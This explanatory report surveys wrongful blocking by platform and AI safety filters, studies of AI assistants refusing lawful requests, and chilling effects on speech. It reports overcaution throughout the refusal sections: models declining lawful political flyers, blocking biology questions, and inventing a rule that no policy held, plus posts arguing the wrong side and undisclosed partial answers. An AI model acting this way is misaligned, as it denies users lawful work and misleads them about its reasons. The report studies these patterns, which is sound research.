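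Large language models have not clearly solved the problem of wrongful blocks. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including general-purpose models, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. A person's treatment therefore depends on which system a platform uses, though the study doesn't establish which system was right.

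The EU's 2026 reports cannot show whether the gap has narrowed, because the template breaks results down by language, not by dialect or social group. A platform could report excellent results for English while making most of its English-language mistakes on one dialect. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram, among the eight platforms, covered all 24 official languages.

### Filters around AI models

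AI developers run similar classifiers on requests and answers, separately from any refusal by the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons. An early version of the filters blocked too many harmless questions to be practical. A later version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic.

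Anthropic reported further improvements with later versions. When it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since first describing the classifiers and by half since May. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. On Meta's own English test, the false positive rate of Llama Guard, a Meta filter that other developers can download, fell from 8.1% in version 2 to 4.0% in version 3. Meta released both versions in 2024.

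| Filter | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38 percentage points | Additional refusals on real traffic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | Refusals on real traffic |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.1% | Harmless items blocked in a test |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.0% | Harmless items blocked in the same test |
| Claude Fable 5's launch filters | under 5% | Sessions sent to another model, rightly or wrongly |

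These figures do not show that Anthropic's filters are 80 times more accurate than Meta's, because Anthropic measured real traffic, which usually contains far fewer difficult cases than a test set. The filters also differ in scope, since Llama Guard covers a wide range of harmful content and Anthropic's filters cover a few dangerous subjects.

Part of the improvement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes from checking in two stages. The first check examines every request and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. In the base-rate example, the first check would send on 59,450 requests, of which 16% are harmful. If the second blocked 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, it would make 9,025 correct blocks and about 2,500 wrongful ones, reducing the wrongful share of blocks from 84% to 22%. The gain would be smaller if both stages made the same mistakes,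 which is likely when a harmless question closely resembles a dangerous one.

Even a wrongful block rate of 0.05% could be a serious obstacle for researchers. If one in 200 requests concerned biology and all of the wrongful blocks fell on those requests, the filter would block 10% of biology questions. A biologist who asked 20 questions a day would then be blocked about twice a day, while most other users would never be blocked. At launch, Fable 5 blocked biology questions much more broadly, which kept biologists from using Anthropic's strongest public model for their ordinary work.

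Cybersecurity filters have a similar problem. In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some risky-looking requests from its coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to an older model. It warned that legitimate security work could also be rerouted, since a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI expected the measure to affect a very small share of traffic, but that forecast covers all users and doesn't give the false positive rate for security researchers. As with the nurse's question about overdoses, a classifier can't tell from the text alone who is asking, which is one reason developers offer special access to verified professionals.

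The platform evidence predicts that AI filters will wrongly block a very small share of all requests, that a large share of their blocks will still be wrong, and that the mistakes will fall mainly on people whose ordinary language resembles forbidden material. Anthropic's figures on real traffic support the first prediction. The second remains untested because none of the figures above measures a filter's precision on real traffic. The treatment of biologists at Fable 5's launch fits the third, although Anthropic chose that block deliberately. A direct test of the third would compare false positive rates for biologists and security researchers with the rate for everyone else.

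## How often AI assistants refuse lawful requests

Published rates of over-refusal range from almost zero to more than half. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026) put 40,800 questions about books to six models and counted 30 refusals, or 0.07%. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that accept spoken requests, and one refused 66% of the harmless requests. Both figures can be right because the two studies used very different requests.

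### Where test requests come from

Many tests use harmless prompts that look harmful. Lu and colleagues contrast "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" with "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" A good model answers the first and refuses the second. Refusal rates on the harmless prompts are useful for comparing models but, as with XSTest, overstate how often models refuse in everyday use.

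Other tests use requests for lawful but controversial content, such as a Facebook post arguing that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The wording of these requests isn't misleading, so a model that refuses one has probably interpreted it correctly, and the refusal reflects either the developer's policy or caution learned in training.

Samples of real use are the best evidence about ordinary users, but developers hold the data, and someone still has to judge which refusals were wrong. The measured rate also depends heavily on the sample, and any of three figures could be quoted as Claude Fable 5's refusal rate. Interconnects quotes figures showing that under 5% of the model's early sessions fell back to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index,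 most of them science questions. It also reports that another tester, Vals AI, said the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

### Library books and alarming speech

Yu and colleagues chose 200 books that people had formally tried to restrict in US schools or libraries, including *1984* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and 200 others of similar age and genre. They asked each model 17 questions about every book, such as whether it was worth reading or suitable for a 14-year-old. The models refused 30 times, and 27 of those refusals concerned the challenged books. That was nine times as many as for the other books, but still only 0.13% of the answers about challenged books.

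This was an easy test in one respect, because the books are already published and often famous, and discussing them gives nobody a new way to cause harm. But many of the questions concerned sex, race or religion, so the test does show that current models don't refuse every controversial question.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, set out to provoke refusals. They took speech that sounds harmful by itself and added background noise that makes it innocent. A shouted threat might come from someone playing a video game. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the samples and judged 92% of the speech harmful on its own, but 95% of the combined recordings harmless. The models' average refusal rates on the combined recordings ranged from 17.8% to 66.2%.

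The researchers also gave each model a combined score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful speech it refused and the share of harmless recordings it answered. These scores imply that Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each refused about 83% of the harmful-sounding speech when they heard it alone. With the innocent background added, Qwen2-Audio refused 18% of these harmless recordings and Gemini refused 66%, so Gemini's extra refusals did not make it safer on this test.

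Much of the problem was that models did not use what they could hear. When Yang and colleagues also supplied a written description of the background, every model's average refusal rate fell. Telling three of the models to reason about the whole scene before answering cut their rates by 23 to 26 percentage points. A system prompt that stressed safety had the opposite effect, raising some rates to as high as 100%. A business that gives a permissive model cautious instructions can therefore cause refusals that tests of the model alone would not predict.

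### Political arguments and Facebook posts

The think tank The Future of Free Speech ran one of the few tests that have been repeated over time. In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave eight models the same 64 prompts on subjects including transgender athletes, reparations for slavery, the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan. They used 24 prompts to ask for the arguments that supporters of a position make, and the other 40 to ask for a Facebook post promoting a position. They counted an answer as a refusal if it declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments.

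| Model | Arguments accepted | Posts accepted | All prompts accepted | Same company's model, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
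| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The six American and French models supplied every set of arguments. Only the two Chinese models refused any, and all their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

Every model except Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 was more resistant to writing posts. Users may publish a post, and a screenshot of it can embarrass the developer. But this resistance does little to protect the public, because anyone who has the arguments can turn them into a post in a few minutes.

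Refusals fell sharply between the two rounds. In February 2024, Anthropic's model wrote none of the requested posts and Google's wrote a third. The team used more prompts in 2025, but the balance between the two tasks hardly changed. The 2024 totals imply that about 35% of prompts asked for arguments that year, compared with 37.5% in 2025. Easier new prompts could explain part of the rise in compliance, but they are unlikely to explain the jump from 0% to 58% for Anthropic's model.

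Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were four prompts apart, and the team submitted each prompt only once, even though a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try. The researchers, who work for an organization that promotes free speech, chose the topics by agreement among themselves. They tested only in English and through the developers' programming interfaces, but a check of 12 prompts in the ordinary chat windows gave similar refusal rates.

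A companion study, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025), drew its subjects from the news. Greene and Shapiro randomly selected 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the United States and used AI models to turn them into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to argue both yes and no on each question, first as a direct answer and then as a social media post. The models refused none of the 4,224 requests.

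However, some of the posts argued the wrong side. When Greene and Shapiro asked for a post answering "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. For example, when asked to oppose $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting, DeepSeek wrote a post calling it "a lifeline for education and culture". Across requests for "yes" and "no" posts, these two models each argued the wrong side about one time in six, compared with 2% or 3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

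Greene and Shapiro treat this as a soft form of moderation, which is convincing for some subjects. DeepSeek defended China when asked to write that it was destabilizing the Middle East. But GPT-4o also switched sides on whether drug arrests in Bali would hurt tourism, which looks more like a mistake, since developers have little reason to censor that subject. The prompt asked for several posts at once and said not to mention the question being answered, which made it easy to mix up the sides. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge which side each post took, and its judgments matched those of human coders 89% of the time. The 11% error rate is large compared with Gemini's 2% or 3%, but it can't easily explain the gap between Gemini and the other two models.

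### Flyers and limericks about governments

The largest test of political requests is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions and that Meta funds through a trust. It covers ten models from six companies, including Meta, which had no role in the research. In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked the models about authorities in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or barely enforce them.

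For each place, the researchers named four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole. They used seven prompts per target and repeated each one five times. In total they made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for a justification of violence or a limerick about it.

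The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. There was no similar gap for the other prompts. The models refused 41% of opinion questions for both groups, and they refused 94% of requests involving violence for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones.

The Board defined refusal broadly. It counted flyers that were neutral or flattering, limericks with nothing negative in them, and opinions that weighed both sides without giving the yes or no that the prompt demanded. This definition catches evasions that a simpler count would miss, but it makes the 41% hard to interpret, since some developers train their models to be even-handed and would call a balanced answer a success. Many of the refusals involving violence were presumably justified too. The flyers and limericks are the best evidence of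 over-refusal, because political criticism of this kind is lawful in most democracies and international human rights law protects it.

Several controls make the gap between 14% and 34% credible. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, which was not one of the places tested, so the laws of those places did not apply to the user. They switched off the cloud providers' optional filters and told each model to follow instructions exactly. They used software to classify the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. This estimate is imprecise (range 2.75 to 27), partly because the study compared only ten places.

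The average also conceals very different models. The Board gives these rates for eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |

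GPT-5.2 was fairly reluctant everywhere, whereas Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro were reluctant almost only about the restrictive places. Two Google models of the same generation behaved quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also in the test on books, where it refused six of 6,800 questions. These differences are strong evidence that refusal rates depend on both the model and the task.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman and the king of Thailand, sometimes with the explanation that it could not target any political leader. The Board found no sign that such a rule existed. A model's explanation for a refusal is also generated text, and it can be wrong even when it sounds like a policy.

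### Why the cause is unknown

The influence of censorship laws on the models is the obvious explanation for the Board's result, but the two groups of places differ in many other ways that could also explain it. A response from Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which fits the censorship explanation. However, protesters face more danger in the restrictive group, and a model trained to protect users might refuse more often for that reason. The training data may also contain fewer flyers and jokes in English about the king of Cambodia than about the US president.

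The legal explanation doesn't fit Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. A learned association between Taiwan and sensitive disputes with China might explain the difference. Turkey is an exception in the other direction, at least for Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote all five flyers against President Erdogan despite Turkey's restrictive speech laws.

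The Board says it cannot identify the cause because it observed only the models' outputs. The caution could come from the training data, later training on how to respond, a deliberate restriction or some combination of these. Researchers could isolate the effect of the law by inventing pairs of countries that differ only in their laws on insulting the government, then asking for the same flyers for both. Comparing a model before and after its safety training would help to show when the caution appeared.

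### What developers report

Developers publish their own results, often in the system cards that accompany new models. These results cover recent models, but they tend to give a direction of change or a comparison rather than a rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also handles unsafe requests more safely. If so, OpenAI improved the model's judgment and did not just make it more permissive. The comparison does not show how often either model refuses.

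Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. The 2% figure may be accurate for Meta's prompts, but Llama 4 refused three of 64 prompts (5%) in the test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. In the Oversight Board's test, it refused none of the requests for critical material about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones.

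Anthropic's recent models show that refusals don't always decline as models improve. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic expects them to trigger more often than those on Opus 5, another of its models. The company chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity tasks. In the earlier formula, a more capable model raises L, and the developer accepts more wrongful blocks until it has a better classifier.

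Some restrictions are very narrow. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard for requests related to building advanced AI models, which triggered on 0.03% of queries and in 0.1% of organizations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that this is rare but warns that many more users may suspect the safeguard whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. The trigger rate is a poor measure of that suspicion.

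### Partial answers in place of refusals

Refusals have also become harder to count because developers increasingly train models to give partial answers. OpenAI adopted one such method, "safe completion", with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the older approach, a model learned to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable, then answer or refuse. With safe completion, OpenAI instead judges the model's response, and the model learns to be as helpful as it can without giving details that would make harm much easier. If a nurse asks about overdoses, the model can explain the warning signs and treatment but leave out a lethal dose, without having to guess who is asking.

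Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is better than its predecessors at choosing when and how to engage with a potentially harmful request, and that it tends to voice concern about the request's purpose earlier in the conversation. A test that sends one message and records the first reply may not show whether a model that voices concern would go on to help or refuse.

Suppose an old model receives 100 harmless questions that sound alarming, refuses 30 and fully answers 70. Its successor refuses 10, partly answers 40 and fully answers 50. The refusal rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, but the number of questions not fully answered has risen from 30 to 50. Users may still be better off overall, depending on how useful the partial answers are. If a partial answer keeps 80% of the value of a full one, the total loss falls from the equivalent of 30 refused questions to 18. If it keeps only 40%,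 the loss rises to 34.

The political studies would each treat partial answers differently. If a user asks for a flyer criticizing a government and receives a neutral one, the Oversight Board counts that as a refusal. Yu and colleagues count a refusal only when a model declines to discuss the book. Greene and Shapiro report outright refusals separately from posts that take the wrong side. Refusal rates from 2024 and 2026 can be safely compared only if the researchers used the same rule both times and applied it to partial answers.

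Warnings are a milder form of refusal. In the test on books, cautionary phrases appeared in 44.6% of answers about challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. Yu and colleagues conclude that models have moved from refusing to warning. However, their software counted expressions such as "explicit" and "mature content" as cautionary, and the largest gap came from a prompt asking why a book had been challenged. An answer to that prompt could mention sexually explicit scenes simply because that was the correct reason. The gap was smaller for most other prompts, and some of it probably does reflect extra caution.

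Counting refusals can also miss changes in what the model says. The Oversight Board found the same 41% refusal rate on opinion questions about places with restrictive and permissive governments, but the answers differed. Models that gave an opinion were more likely to advise against protesting when the government was restrictive. In 57% of those cases the model's reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Advice to stay safe may be sensible for someone in Riyadh, but the researchers had not said that the user was there.

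### How often an ordinary user is refused

The figures on real traffic cover safety filters more than refusals by the models, so any estimate for an ordinary user needs assumptions. One approach is to estimate plain and contested requests separately. For plain requests, the 0.07% rate from the test on books is a reasonable estimate, though perhaps a high one, since most people ask about recipes and spreadsheets more often than about banned novels. For lawful requests that are politically contested or sound alarming, the tests of text models suggest a rate of roughly 5% to 30%, depending on the model and the task.

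The share of requests that are contested is the weakest assumption. The table uses 2% for a typical user and 50% for someone who mostly writes about politics.

| | Typical user | Political writer |
|---|---|---|
| Contested requests per 1,000 | 20 | 500 |
| Wrongful refusals per 1,000, if models refuse 5% of contested requests | 1.7 | 25 |
| Wrongful refusals per 1,000, if models refuse 30% of contested requests | 6.7 | 150 |

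A typical user who made ten requests a day would get between 6 and 24 wrongful refusals a year, and the political writer would get between 90 and 550. Filters would add little for most people, because Anthropic's rate of 0.05% on real traffic comes to about two refusals a year for the same number of requests, and some of those would be correct.

These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. The political tests used models from 2025 and early 2026, and the newest ones may refuse less. The estimates also exclude partial answers, spoken requests and the extra restrictions on teenagers' accounts. A developer could replace them with a direct measurement by having reviewers label a random sample of refused requests from real conversations.

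### Breadth, variation and fear of liability

Tests of AI models don't show the broad restriction of lawful material that a strong reading of the evidence on platform liability predicts. Models discussed challenged books almost without exception, and six of the eight in the 2025 test gave arguments for every controversial position put to them.

Variation between companies is further evidence against a purely legal explanation. Grok 4 accepted all 64 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 73%, although both come from American companies that face the same federal law. Legal risk may still matter to both companies, but the difference must come from something else, such as their customers, their concern for their reputation or their views about what a model should do.

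The evidence better fits a narrower prediction, that some models refuse lawful requests at substantial rates when the requests are doubtful and refusing does the developer little harm. Requests for political posts fit this pattern, as did biology questions when Fable 5 launched.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and refused all five against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia. This pattern does not fit a fear of liability, because an American developer has far more to fear from the US president, whose government can investigate it, than from the king of Cambodia. A closer parallel is the platform classifier that learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. If models have similarly learned to associate certain countries with trouble, weaker liability laws would do little to reduce these refusals, but better training data might reduce them a lot.

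## Whether removals and refusals discourage later speech

Error rates count only blocked posts and refused questions. If a removal or refusal leads someone to avoid the subject afterward, error rates leave out whatever that person would have written. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people decide not to say or seek something lawful because they fear the consequences.

Someone might post less after a removal out of fear, or because they learned the rule and started to follow it, which is usually what the service wanted. They may also have moved to another service, where they say the same things as before. The number of posts can fall in all three cases, so researchers need more detailed evidence to tell them apart.

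| What researchers could measure | Fear of a penalty | Following a learned rule | Moving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Lawful posts on nearby subjects | Fall | Little change | Fall |
| Posts on unrelated subjects | Little change | Little change | Fall |
| Activity on other services | No rise | No rise | Rises |

Wrongful removals make these differences less clear. Someone whose lawful post is removed may wrongly conclude that a rule forbids its subject, and then avoid the subject even if they aren't afraid.

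An author who fears a penalty makes a calculation similar to the one that leads platforms to remove too much. The author stays silent if speaking is worth less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it. If a post is worth $1 to its author and the penalty is $10,000, the author stays silent if they think the chance of being penalized is above 1 in 10,000. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models mathematically how people respond to an authority and separates three influences on this decision: how closely the authority watches, how much dissent it tolerates and how severely it punishes.

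### What people expect they would do

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney has done much of the research on online chilling effects. In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), he surveyed 1,212 US internet users about how they would react to several hypothetical situations.

| Situation | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say |
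|---|---|---|
| They receive a legal notice about something they posted | 75% | 81% |
| The government monitors online activity | 62% | 78% |
| A friend posts about receiving a legal notice | – | 76% |
| A vague new law bans cyberbullying | 39% | 69% |
| An internet company monitors online activity | – | 61% |

The ranking is more informative than the percentages. A threat addressed to one person worried respondents more than a general law, and hearing that a friend had received a notice worried them almost as much as receiving one themselves. Most said they would be unlikely to repost the disputed material, though 15% said the notice would make them likely to.

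The main objection is that people are poor judges of what they would do. Other research has repeatedly found that people who say they worry about online privacy do little to protect it. The questions also don't isolate fear, since someone who agrees that a copyright notice would make them "more careful" may mean that they would stop sharing pirated films.

In *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) examined 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received copyright notices. He found that telling people about their legal rights can reduce the discouraging effect on later speech, which suggests that some of it comes from uncertainty. But the survey part of that work used hypothetical scenarios, as Penney explained to Lumen.

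A survey of more than 2,200 American social media users did distinguish speaking less from leaving the platform. It followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm improperly obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. According to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's 2025 book on chilling effects, 25% of respondents reported censoring their Facebook posts, 19% reported posting less and 10% reported deleting or deactivating their accounts. These reports of past behavior are somewhat better evidence than predictions, but people may still have blamed the scandal for changes they would have made anyway.

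### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents about the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of the internet, which came from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used the disclosures to study what people read. He took 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a US government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles received more than 81 million views in that time.

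Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. Allowing for the existing trend, Penney estimated an immediate drop of just under 25%, excluding the article on Hamas, whose traffic had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that month, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that the general decline doesn't explain. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a smaller drop, 5%, in Google searches for sensitive terms.

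Comparison groups strengthen Penney's case. In his most careful estimate, views of the 30 terrorism articles that raters considered most sensitive fell by about 25%. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by 7%, which was not statistically significant, and views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines, barely changed.

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is still a plausible rival explanation. Interest in terrorism may have been unusually high just before the disclosures and then returned to normal, a pattern that articles about bridges would not have shown.

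The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for a sudden drop. Across all 48 articles, the long-term trend did not change significantly. It turned downward only when Penney excluded the Hamas article. His data end 14 months after the disclosures, and page views can't show whether readers avoided the subject or read about it elsewhere.

If fear caused the drop, it was probably not fear of prosecution, because there was no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia. Penney suggests that readers worried about ending up on a list or being seen as deviant. A vague worry about who is watching can apparently keep people from lawful reading.

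### Twitter after copyright takedowns

In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5,171,111 tweets from 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received automated copyright takedown notices. They found that people posted less after a notice. Daily activity had been rising slightly beforehand, but it declined afterwards. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society puts the reduction at 3.2%.

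The 3.2% reduction in tweets is far smaller than Penney's 75% might suggest, but the 75% is a share of people, not tweets. If three-quarters of people each posted slightly less, the total could fall by 3.2%. The researchers also did not analyze what the tweets said, so the missing ones could have been lawful opinions or pirated football clips.

Another problem is that people may be more likely to get a notice when they are posting a lot. If someone who normally posts 10 tweets a day receives a notice during a week when they post 12 a day, a return to normal would look like a 17% reduction even if they never read the notice. A rise before the notice and a decline after it is roughly what this would produce, so some of the measured effect may not come from the notice.

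In *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), Srinivasan and colleagues studied a debating forum on Reddit. Comparing behavior before and after a removal can't separate the effect of the removal from the effect of having written a bad comment, perhaps in a bad mood. They therefore used the delay before moderators acted to compare people whose comments had already been removed with people whose comments had not yet been removed. Removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but they found no evidence of other improvements.

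### Learning the rule, or leaving

The largest study of automated moderation, *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023), suggests that moderation makes users more likely to follow the rules. The study used data on 412 million Facebook comments to compare those that scored just above the threshold for automatic action with those that scored just below it. The two groups were nearly identical except for what the software did to them, so this design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

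Deleting a Facebook comment reduced its author's later rule-breaking for longer than it reduced their commenting in general. People seem to have changed how they commented more than whether they did, much like the most toxic German Twitter users under the NetzDG. The study relied on Facebook's own systems to identify rule-breaking, so someone who learned to insult people in words the software didn't recognize would have been counted as following the rules. The study also didn't measure whether people started to avoid lawful subjects.

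A larger intervention can lead some users to leave and others to follow the rules. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's 2015 ban on two hateful forums in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). More of the forums' users than expected stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Reddit's data could not show how much of the abuse had moved to other sites.

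Removals can also fail to stop people from discussing a subject. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) found that several clusters of vaccine-skeptical accounts produced a growing share of tweets about vaccines despite Twitter's removals and bans. Their share may have grown because other people lost interest, not because they tweeted more, but the growth is hard to reconcile with widespread silence among the skeptics.

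### Fear without a removal

The clearest recent evidence that fear discourages speech comes from Turkey, where a 2020 law required social media companies to open local offices and give the government user data on request. In *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, Magesan, Morales and Muço (2026) studied more than 700 Twitter users and 7 million posts. They compared people who had publicly criticized the law when it was announced with people it was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. After the law took effect, the critics and political exiles posted 15–20% fewer tweets.

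Rule-learning explains the drop poorly, because the requirements applied to companies and gave users no new rule about what to post. The platforms had also complied only to a limited extent, so Magesan and colleagues attribute the drop to people expecting enforcement. The effect disappeared in the long run, which also fits fear of enforcement, since people could see that little had happened. However, the researchers chose critics who had spoken out when the law was announced, and some may have been unusually active then and later returned to normal.

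*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* cites research finding that Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political subjects after a new national security law. Users may have moved away from politics to obey the law, but deleting years-old posts looks more like an attempt to avoid punishment.

### Penney's broader theory

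Legal scholars have long doubted that anyone could prove a chilling effect. Frederick Schauer, who wrote the classic account in 1978, thought its assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable". Daniel Solove later explained that nobody can know what people would have said otherwise, and that simply believing people who say they were silenced would let anyone establish a chilling effect. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance partly because the claimed harms were too speculative.

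In his 2025 book, Penney responds with a broader theory that chilling effects are a powerful form of conformity, in which people who feel threatened act as they think others expect. The effect is stronger when people are observed, are unsure of the rules, face a personal threat, or face someone with power. This theory explains the Wikipedia result better than fear of prosecution does. It also suggests that frightened people may repeat the approved opinion as well as withhold their own.

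The theory's breadth makes it harder to test. Penney allows that conformity can produce silence, compliance or even more extreme speech, depending on the norms of a person's group, and that people may not notice they are conforming. Almost any change in behavior could fit the theory unless researchers specify the relevant norm beforehand. When judging moderation, it also helps to distinguish fear from ordinary rule-following, because a service might want users to follow its rules and still regard their fear as a harm.

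### After an assistant refuses

Most of the conditions that make people afraid to speak are weak when an assistant refuses a question. The user's friends don't see the refusal, and it doesn't damage the user's public reputation. Usually the only penalty is the missing answer, and the user can rephrase the question in seconds, open another assistant or use a search engine. Uncertainty is the exception, because users rarely know what the assistant will refuse, and a bad explanation from the assistant can make this worse.

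Research on how people react has mostly measured opinions. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 responses to potentially sensitive requests. The researchers assigned each participant a motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants then rated a full answer, a vague partial answer or one of three kinds of open refusal on seven-point scales.

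Every alternative to a full answer reduced people's stated willingness to use the assistant again. Flat refusals reduced it most, by more than twice as much as partial answers. This suggests a real possibility that users would leave, but participants were playing a role in a single exchange, did not need the answer, and could not rephrase the question or leave. They could also say they were less willing to return without facing the consequences of switching, which can include losing saved conversations or paying for a second subscription.

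Zheng and colleagues made their partial answers deliberately vague and didn't disclose that the assistant was holding something back. A user who doesn't notice the omission has no reason to rephrase or look elsewhere. Partial answers could therefore keep such users satisfied while leaving them less informed than an open refusal would, at least on subjects where they could easily have found the answer elsewhere.

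The kind of response also predicted what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers controlled for the assigned motive. If this carries over to real use, repeated refusals could teach people that a lawful question is improper. But the result may only mean that participants who liked an answer rated it highly on everything.

In interviews for *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), Chinese women described using an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. One felt "humiliated" when it replied "Please don't say that" and the conversation abruptly ended. Another said she had found ways to avoid banned words. A user who gets around a filter may still feel watched, so rephrasing doesn't always mean that a block did no harm. These are individual accounts from a country with extensive state censorship, so they can't show how common either reaction is elsewhere.

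### Fear of who might read the conversation

Fear is more plausible when a conversation can have consequences outside the chat, such as a closed account or a police report. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that human reviewers may examine conversations in which users appear to plan to harm others, and that it may alert the police to imminent threats of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. A month earlier, Sam Altman had warned that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal confidentiality of those with a therapist or lawyer.

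The risk of losing an account can discourage people from asking questions even if the police never become involved. Suppose a security researcher would lose $2,000 worth of work if a developer closed their account, and an answer is worth $5 to them. They would do better not to ask if they thought the chance of a ban was more than 1 in 400. Someone with a free account and three alternatives would barely care about a ban. So the people with the most to lose may be the professionals whom filters already block most often.

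*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examined how women seek sexual and reproductive health information from chatbots. Nine participants worried about government access to conversations on subjects such as abortion. Some thought that particular words, or a user's location, could cause a system to flag a conversation as criminal. Others expected chatbots to treat abortion like any other subject, or just more cautiously.

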